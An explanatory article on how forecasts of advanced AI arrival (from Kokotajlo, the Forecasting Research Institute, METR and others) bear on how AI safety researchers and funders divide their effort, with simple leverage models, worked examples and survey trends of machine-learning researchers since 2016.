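# How researchers' beliefs about AI timelines shape their safety priorities

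## What are AI timelines, and where do forecasts stand?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some very advanced level, such as being able to do most of the work people now do. Estimates from researchers, companies and professional forecasters differ by decades. This disagreement matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or goals their makers never intended, because much of the field's work is preparation that has to be ready in time. A researcher who expects very advanced AI in 2029 might therefore do more safety work than one who expects it in 2050, or choose different projects. Whether researchers behave this way is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because two people who name the same year may have different events in mind and very different degrees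 of confidence.

### Timelines as probability distributions

Most forecasters hold a probability distribution, which spreads their confidence over all the years in which the event might happen. Three figures commonly summarize this distribution. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The 80% interval covers the middle 80% of the probability, leaving out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%.

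Daniel Kokotajlo is a leading advocate of short timelines, the view that very advanced AI is likely within a few years. A former OpenAI researcher, he works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

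The figures are so far apart because the curve is lopsided, since the event cannot happen before today but has no latest possible date. Ord also divides the curve by American presidential terms, giving 28% of the probability to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms together. A listener who heard only "four years" would probably take it to mean three to five and miss nearly all of this spread.

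Several newspapers confused the mode with the median around the start of 2026, when they reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that they had compared the old modal year, 2027, with newer medians. His median did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, but that is a smaller shift than if it had started from 2027.

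The same post gives his earlier medians as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020 (both reconstructed from answers to related questions), then 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. His median has moved again since Ord wrote. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's medians for top-expert AI moved about a year and a half earlier between January and April 2026. In August, a reader commented under Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Anyone who studies how timelines affect behaviour therefore has to record when a person made a forecast as well as the date they forecast.

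### Which milestone the date refers to

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed thousands of AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes manual work, so HLMI also requires capable robots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, but forecasters set different thresholds for it. Ord notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualified as AGI.

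Transformative AI is a milestone defined by AI's effects. Ord uses the term for AI that brings changes on the scale of a civilisation, and offers some markers: AI could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. These markers could be reached years apart.

A narrower milestone is the full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems build their successors. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier step toward this, the Automated Coder. An AI company has reached that step when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

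For planning safety work, the relevant milestone is the one after which the work can no longer do much good. Ord chooses transformative AI for this reason, since most plans should produce their benefits before the world changes that much. His definition is vague, and people may argue for years over whether AI "could take over". But a more precise milestone can depend on details that matter little to when a safety measure has to be in place. For example, to forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs, a forecaster must guess how hard the last few jobs are to automate and whether law or personal ties will keep people in some of them.

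The deadline might also fall earlier than Ord's milestone. In a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argued that once AI automates its own research, progress could be faster than any attempt to make the resulting systems trustworthy, and that a few months would probably not be enough. A researcher who agrees should treat the date of full research automation as the deadline, while one who expects years to pass between that date and civilisational change has more time.

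### Forecasts in 2026

The broadest recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute questioned its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. Smaller groups build explicit models. The AI Futures Project revises its estimates every few months, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a rival model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The central estimates run from 2028 to 2050.

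| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
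| METR | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, interview | Summer 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 |

The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. Under the assumption that it happens, the experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so their unconditional median would fall between those years. Agreement among panellists may also lag behind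 the technology. A footnote to the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts are too late. The institute also asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that AI completes with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected by December had already happened. But this is one benchmark covering one kind of work, and it is weak evidence about when AI will outperform professionals in every office occupation.

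The early dates are based on extrapolation. In its August update, the AI Futures Project described a simple version of its preferred method, which uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Growing uplift minus one from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for present uplift. Starting from that value instead of 2, with the other guesses unchanged, moves the milestone to the spring of 2030.

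Two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on time horizons, gave the project similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only a modest reason for confidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Critics have also found the time-horizon method fragile. METR points out that changing a single assumption, whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model.

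The August forecasts were slightly earlier than those of April, but the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Even on that assumption, its members allow for delay. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it will arrive by January 2035.

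AI companies have begun to publish internal data on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is one of several metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and is based on ratings by the company's own models. The estimate for February was under 1%. This steep rise fits forecasts of earlier dates better than forecasts of later ones. But the share of work Claude leads does not measure how fast research moves, because the parts that people do may still limit the pace.

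Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Working closely with AI does not guarantee a good forecast. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at around 6%.

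More data will not necessarily resolve these disagreements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But someone can expect rapid gains and still predict a late date for HLMI because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, so the two could see the same scores rise and still disagree as much as before.

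### How "long" timelines became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next thirty. Toner notes that in 2016 one writer used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. By 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics alike were forecasting it in three to twenty years, and the later end of that range is roughly what used to count as short.

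Toner's observation holds better for people who follow AI closely than for those who don't. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon take their jobs. Even the 2050 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts falls outside Toner's range. Her point still affects how to read older evidence, because a researcher who reported "short timelines" in 2015 and one who did so in 2025 may have meant dates a decade or more apart. A comparison of their priorities has to use the years they had in mind.

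### Stated dates, felt urgency and action

The date a forecaster gives is not always an independent judgement. It can reflect deference, which means moving an estimate towards other people's because they hold it. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, for instance, is longer than his own reading of the data suggests, partly because two colleagues he respects think progress is slower. In the AI Futures Project's account of its past forecasts, Lifland attributes one shift in his median, from 2038 to 2035, partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. If a whole research community holds early dates, some of that agreement comes from its members influencing one another.

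Felt urgency, the emotional sense that a danger is close, may not match the probability a person assigns to that danger. Ord imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. The mayor does not dispute the probability but feels no urgency about it. Conversely, someone whose median AI forecast is 2050 may lie awake over the 10% chance they assign to the next few years.

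What people do with their time, money and careers sometimes depends closely on when they expect AGI. In February 2024 Kokotajlo said he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%. In other cases, a proportionally large disagreement about dates makes little practical difference. Lifland has pointed out that if Kokotajlo's median were one day away and his own ten days away, they would have much the same reasons to act. Survey questions about whether society should give safety a higher priority record respondents' opinions, not what they do at work.

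Safety prioritisation also has two parts: how much effort goes into making AI safe, and how that effort is divided among kinds of work. A doctoral student who drops a theoretical safety thesis to test a company's current models for deception changes the kind of safety work being done but not the amount. An engineer who gives up improving a chatbot to run the same tests adds to the amount, though both might cite the same short timeline as their reason.

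## Should an earlier expected date change what safety researchers work on?

A researcher who comes to expect advanced AI sooner should usually give more weight to work that can help soon. How much more depends on leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if advanced AI arrives at a particular time. Two people with the same forecast can reasonably choose different projects because they disagree about leverage.

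### Weighting each period by probability and leverage

The argument for favouring early scenarios predates today's forecasts. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things being equal, people should work on existential risks early and prioritise those that might come soon, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later. Applying this to AI, he suggested that the field might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon. He thought these scenarios relatively unlikely, but if one of them happened, there would be no later chance to prepare.

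A simple rule captures the argument. Divide the future into periods in which advanced AI might arrive. For each period, multiply its probability, p, by the leverage of work aimed at it, L, to get a weight:

w = p × L

A period with a 10% chance and a leverage of 5 has the same weight as one with a 50% chance and a leverage of 1.

How a research community should use these weights to divide its effort depends on how fast returns diminish. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If the community spends x hours preparing for a period with weight w, the expected benefit is w × ln(x), and one more hour adds w/x. The division is best when moving an hour from one period to another would gain nothing. This requires w/x to be equal across periods, so effort should be proportional to weight.

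The assumption of logarithmic returns has some support. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* starts from the idea that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy also treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default.

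A single researcher works too few hours to change x noticeably, so they don't need to divide their time among the options. They should choose the option with the highest expected marginal value, which is w/x multiplied by how well suited they are to the work.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a community gives advanced AI a 25% chance of arriving early, 40% in a middle period and 35% late. It thinks effort aimed at early arrival has three times the leverage of effort aimed at the middle period, and effort aimed at late arrival has a third of the middle period's leverage. Multiplying each probability by its relative leverage gives weights of 0.75, 0.40 and about 0.12, so 59% of the effort should go to preparing for early arrival. The table compares this result with those from changing the community's forecast and changing its view of leverage.

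| Invented case | Probability (early / middle / late) | Leverage (early / middle / late) | Share of effort (early / middle / late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 / 40 / 35% | 3, 1, 1/3 | 59 / 32 / 9% |
| Earlier forecast | 35 / 35 / 30% | 3, 1, 1/3 | 70 / 23 / 7% |
| Different leverage | 25 / 40 / 35% | 1, 1.4, 1 | 22 / 48 / 30% |

Raising the probability of early arrival by ten percentage points shifts 11% of the effort, while changing the leverage figures shifts 37% of it the other way. For a change of forecast alone to have that larger effect, the community would have to cut its probability of early arrival from 25% to about 6%. Some people's forecasts have moved that far. In 2020, Kokotajlo's median went from about 2050 to 2030. But the updates that forecasters publish every few months are usually much smaller.

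The split also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Open Philanthropy has modelled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve that flattens more slowly. For curves of this family, effort should be proportional to w raised to the power 1/η, where η measures how fast returns diminish. η is 1 for logarithmic returns and 0.375 for the GiveWell curve. With the starting point above, an η of 0.375 would put 84% of the effort toward early arrival and less than 1% toward late arrival. Nobody has measured η for AI safety research, so the right split can't be calculated precisely.

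For an individual, other people's choices can matter more than any of this. Suppose the community's ideal split between early arrival, the middle period and late arrival is 59/32/9, but its actual split is 80/15/5. An extra hour is worth 0.74 (59/80) for early arrival, 2.1 (32/15) for the middle period and 1.8 (9/5) for late arrival. A researcher who is equally good at everything should work on the middle period, even though early arrival has the largest weight.

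People often say that early scenarios have high leverage because few people are preparing for them. That is a good reason for one more person to prepare for them. But if a community includes its own neglect of a period in L and then uses L to set its ideal split, it counts that neglect twice.

### Is leverage higher if AI comes early?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short timelines. He thinks this work is more neglected, and easier to target because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. He also thinks early arrival is riskier, so most projects would have more risk to reduce, and that people may think better about a concrete, nearby problem.

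In spring 2026 he gave full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. Testing today's models for deception, for instance, could train researchers and produce methods that remain useful for years. A plan for an international institution that would take 15 years to build would help little if AI came in 2028.

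Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that people who prepare for early arrival will have time to make new plans if AI progress turns out to be slow, whereas people who prepare for late arrival may have no time if it is fast. This suggests doing short-timelines work now and leaving the rest for later. But some of the rest can't wait. As Delaney acknowledges, a movement that needs ten years of growth can't start two years before the deadline.

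His considerations also show why people with the same forecast may disagree. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger in unusually early scenarios and prepare for those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see little hope in early scenarios and concentrate on later ones, where they think success is possible.

A simple model can support either position. Suppose the chance of success, s, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. The gain from a little more effort is then proportional to s × (1 − s), which is largest when the chance of success is 50%. An optimist might give humanity a 50% chance if AI comes early and 90% if it comes late. Effort then does 2.8 times as much good in the early case (0.25/0.09). A pessimist might put the chances at 5% and 50%, in which case effort does about five times as much good in the late case (0.25/0.0475).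 These percentages are also invented, but they show that effort doesn't always do more good when the danger is greater. Greenblatt's argument assumes that it does for most projects.

An earlier expected date might also lead a pessimist to move from technical research to political campaigning. If there is too little time to make very advanced AI safe, slowing its development may be worth more than another research project.

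Delaney finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger overall. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which one thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening. He admits that this is very simplistic and that the proper method is to weigh an action's effects across all possible dates.

### Leverage depends on the kind of work

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, is a more detailed attempt to estimate leverage. It compares worlds in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

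Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways of doing good. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is to improve the futures in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids a takeover. In both cases the second factor is easy to forget. For instance, preventing a takeover in 2027 does less good if a dictator is then likely to seize power.

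To compare the value of futures without a takeover, each of them guessed four probabilities for each date: the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to enough people with good values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Taylor's guesses for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Her results for 2035 and 2045 were 0.27 and 0.14. MacAskill's results were far lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but only the ratios between dates matter.

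Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 future as the most valuable, worth 29% more than the 2027 future on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. The 2027 future is less valuable mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely, and the 2045 future mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, have more influence.

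These figures are fragile. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, and correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. More importantly, Forethought describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". Taylor and MacAskill initially thought later futures would be better, and they say they could have ranked the 2027 future highest if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

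A person's leverage also depends on whether they offer skills or money. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would clear the 30–50% hurdle and should focus on shorter timelines. With little time left, skilled people would be in short supply, while money would be harder to use because new organisations could not absorb tens of billions of dollars before the deadline. Funders should therefore aim closer to 2035. By then there would be more projects to support, and funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers and under reliable control.

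Growth in the resources available for AI safety strengthens the case for focusing on scenarios where AI arrives later. The effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's workers and funders, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other funders would also have more time to notice the problem, so the community's contribution might matter less.

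Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour focusing on timelines around 2045 for work that aims to improve the future. They think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, because society will have learned more and progress will probably be slower once AI automates its own research. They don't know whether improving the future would also be easier in that case. Researchers would have more time to understand the problem, but the safety community might have less influence if governments or Chinese companies were leading AI development.

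If they are right, preventing takeover should gain weight relative to improving what comes afterwards as probability moves towards 2027. Greenblatt calls the case for such "better futures" work the counterargument he has most sympathy with. He doubts that a large share of effort should go to it or that its leverage is higher on long timelines, but he is very uncertain about both.

### When a project takes years

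Most researchers face the more practical question of whether to start a project that might not be finished in time. Ord once decided against writing another book because he thought there wasn't enough time. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes only 20% of the book's expected value. A book that would otherwise be twice as useful as the next best project is still the better choice.

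This calculation leaves out leverage. Suppose work finished before an early arrival does three times as much good as work finished before a later one. A quick project as useful as the book would then be worth 1.4 units (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), compared with 0.8 for the book, so the book would have 57% of the quick project's value. Ord recognises this, and says the present neglect of AI safety can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

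In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety focus on it too much. He thinks they underrate work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising through a government. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had the opposite worry, that the field was neglecting early scenarios. It is hard to tell whether Ord is right, because he says himself that nobody can easily see the field's full portfolio, and Delaney lists measuring it as work still to do.

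In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, a loss that can still be worth accepting if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives. He also warned against choosing the plan that minimises regret. Someone whose project becomes obsolete after three years may feel foolish, but the decision could still have been right given what they knew.

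Ord thinks the field as a whole should spread its work across possible dates. In his volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, but it should also start on earthworks that could divert the lava from a later eruption. The same person doesn't have to do both. People well placed to achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. Delaney likewise thinks that employees of leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast.

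A second example shows how strongly such choices can depend on leverage. In the newsletter Multiplier in 2026, Trevor Levin imagined someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If the student treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the two options are equal. Starting work in 2027 gives seven years at ordinary effectiveness, and starting in 2029 gives five years at 1.4 times that, which is also worth seven ordinary years.

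Levin argues that plans should be based on when the most important decisions about AI will be made, since some will come before the technical milestone and others after it. He took his estimate from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly 15% of the decisions' importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On these figures the degree is worthwhile. By the end of 2036, the student would have 60 points without it (15 + 25 + 20) and 63 with it, because they would miss the first 15 points but get 1.4 times the remaining 45.

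Levin then accounts for leverage, assuming that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 has a third of the leverage of work in 2029–2036. After rescaling, the four periods have weights of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gets about 87 points without the degree and about 60 with it, so the degree is a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier of three. With Greenblatt's dates unchanged, the two options are equally good if work before 2029 has 1.2 times the leverage of later work, and skipping the degree is better if the multiplier is higher. The direction of the adjustment is easier to defend than its size. Levin says his figures may be completely wrong, since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a funder's 2024 internal survey.

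He also notes that a degree is a relatively flexible investment. Researchers preparing for a distant date have to guess which companies, governments and techniques will matter by then. The same uncertainty affects Ord's long projects, but he concludes that if the world of 2035 will look very different, people should be more open to plans that would fail today and less attached to plans that depend on who currently holds power.

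### How fast to spend

The expected date of AGI can also affect how much safety work happens now and how much waits. In one simple model, the managers of a charitable fund start with a fixed amount of money and decide once per decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if they haven't funded enough research by the time it arrives, but if they have, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

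If the median AGI date is about 2050, the fund should spend up to roughly 3% of its money per year. If the median is a century away, it should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% per year. If the median is ten years away, it should spend 5% per year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't come. An earlier date therefore calls for faster spending, but no more than 5% per year in these cases.

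That ceiling is low partly because the model values money left over after AGI. An earlier version gave that money no value, and its best plan spent a much larger share of the fund per decade, and in some conditions all of it. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly. In practice, a funder who waits until the last few years may find too few trained researchers to hire, which is a reason to spend earlier on building the field. The general finding that shorter timelines favour faster spending is more credible than any of the percentages.

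When the resource is people's time, recruitment and training take the place of investment. With a 20% return on recruitment and a median date of 2050, the model implies that the community should only recruit until 2050 and then begin research. This odd result ignores how much recruits learn from research already under way. Still, it shows why a distant date can be a reason to put recruitment and training ahead of research.

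### Can AI finish long-term research?

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, from April 2025, argues that research can be valuable even if it is unfinished when advanced AI arrives, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. If AI systems take over much of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, someone will have to tell them what to work on. Partial progress on a difficult theory would let researchers give more precise instructions and rely less on the AI's own judgement. The post applies this especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to have goals and make decisions, which could be decades from practical use without AI's help.

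One commenter replied that short timelines probably still reduce the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. If that guess is right, the possibility of a handover matters little to someone who gives early arrival a 25% chance, because their long-term research keeps 77.5% of its value instead of 75%. For someone who puts the chance at 90%, the research keeps 19% of its value instead of 10%, almost twice as much. The argument therefore matters most to people with very short timelines, who have the strongest reason to abandon long-term research.

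The handover could fail in several ways. AI companies might reserve most of their computing power for research that their leaders favour, leaving none for unpopular theories. Another commenter answered that outside researchers could use public models, as they do now, provided at least one leading company kept selling access. The AI might also be untrustworthy, which is a serious weakness because the plan relies on it to solve the problem of trustworthiness. And if the human theory is wrong, it could misdirect the AI.

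AI can now settle hard questions that people have already stated precisely. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord said he was impressed by its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. He also pointed out that AI has recently improved most at tasks like mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked automatically during training. Much of alignment theory has no such check, because people haven't agreed on what a solution would look like. Researchers doing long-term work who expect advanced AI soon might therefore do the most good by turning vague questions into ones with verifiable answers.

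### Should a good plan depend on the date at all?

Some people think the field spends too much time on these calculations. Holly Elmore (2025) argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan is probably too fragile to pursue if every small update to a forecast matters to it. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. She considers a pause worthwhile whether AI arrives sooner or later than expected.

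She also described a common planning error, in which people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with a worse project. They treat their median date as a deadline and forget that AI may come later, or that a project can do good before its peak. A doctoral student, for example, can organise other students long before finishing the thesis. Like Ord and Levin, Elmore rejects planning around a single year.

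Under the weighting rule, the expected date matters only if a different date would change which option ranks first. Elmore claims that a strong option ranks first under any reasonable forecast. The replies to her essay list several decisions for which this is false.

- A philanthropist deciding when to spend has less reason to wait if the key decisions are only a few years away, as Levin pointed out.
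- Levin also noted that technical safety research is worth more if the first transformative systems resemble present ones.
- A political specialist should lean more towards working with Republicans the more likely transformative AI is before January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. On longer timelines, Delaney observed, Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency.

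All of these depend on fairly large differences in the expected date. David Manheim, another commenter, argued that a government facing 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that it mattered whether AGI was two, five, twenty or many more years away, but that finer distinctions often didn't matter. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans every month. But he thought timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider their plans.

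An organisation can rely less on forecasts by preparing safety measures that it could introduce quickly if needed, as Google DeepMind aims to do. This works better for a monitoring system than for a treaty or a new research field, which take years to establish.

Elmore's example, a campaign for a pause, depends on dates more than she suggests. Caleb Parikh replied that such a campaign has to decide how quickly to use its money and staff, and what to prepare before the first serious AI accident. Another commenter raised an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that pushing for a pause too early could ruin the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Elmore answered that campaigners don't have a fixed amount of influence to save, and that people are more likely to support a pause after an accident if they already know about the idea. If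 she is right, campaigning now makes sense on almost any timeline, but if influence does run out, the campaign needs a forecast as much as the research projects do.

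## Do researchers who expect AI sooner give safety a higher priority?

Surveys of AI researchers show at most a weak link between expecting advanced AI sooner and wanting more work on safety. Support for safety research rose sharply after 2016, while forecasts for human-level AI barely changed. Between 2022 and 2023, those forecasts moved 13 years earlier, but support hardly changed. Among people who lead work on AI safety, those who expect advanced AI sooner tend to see more danger, but this pattern is weak and has several possible explanations.

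### Support for safety research since 2016

Four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences have included similar questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, from 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) described another, from 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared two more, from 2022 and 2023, with the 2016 results.

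Each survey asked how much priority AI safety should have compared with now, with five answers from "much less" to "much more". Grace's three surveys also asked when HLMI and the full automation of labour would become feasible. HLMI requires machines to surpass people at every task, while full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

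| Survey | Answers to the safety question | Want safety prioritised more | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 47–49% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | Up to 524 | 68% | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 2047 | 2116 |

The first report on the 2016 survey gives 48% in its text, but the figures in its table add up to 47%, and the later comparison gives 49%. The 2019 date comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which cites it as that survey's median for human-level AI, so it may not refer to exactly the same milestone as the other dates.

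Researchers' support for more safety work rose by about 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year and the date for full automation moved 28 years further away. If nearer dates made researchers want more safety work, support should have risen most between 2022 and 2023, but it rose by two points.

Given sampling error, the true change between 2022 and 2023 could plausibly be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of eight, while the earlier rise was probably between 10 and 28 points. The shift in dates may therefore have increased support somewhat in 2023. It may also have come too late to show its full effect, if the researchers most open to the idea had already been persuaded by 2022.

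Even if the forecast date stays the same, the expected wait gets shorter each year. Respondents expected HLMI in 45 years in the 2016 survey, 37 years in the 2022 survey and 24 years in the 2023 survey. By this measure, AI did come closer between 2016 and 2022, but support for giving safety a higher priority didn't rise in proportion. It rose by 19 points as the wait shortened by eight years, then by two points as it shortened by 13. The early end of the forecasts, which can matter most for planning, doesn't match the changes in support either. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey.

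Zhang and colleagues warned that their new definition of safety might explain part of the jump to 68%. They described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The 2016 survey had described it as research that aims mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than improve its abilities. But the 2022 survey returned to the older wording and also found 68%, so the new definition can't explain the rise from 2016 to 2022.

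The samples also changed, as Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two the year before. This probably made little difference, because researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as the rest, and the two groups' HLMI forecasts differed by about three months.

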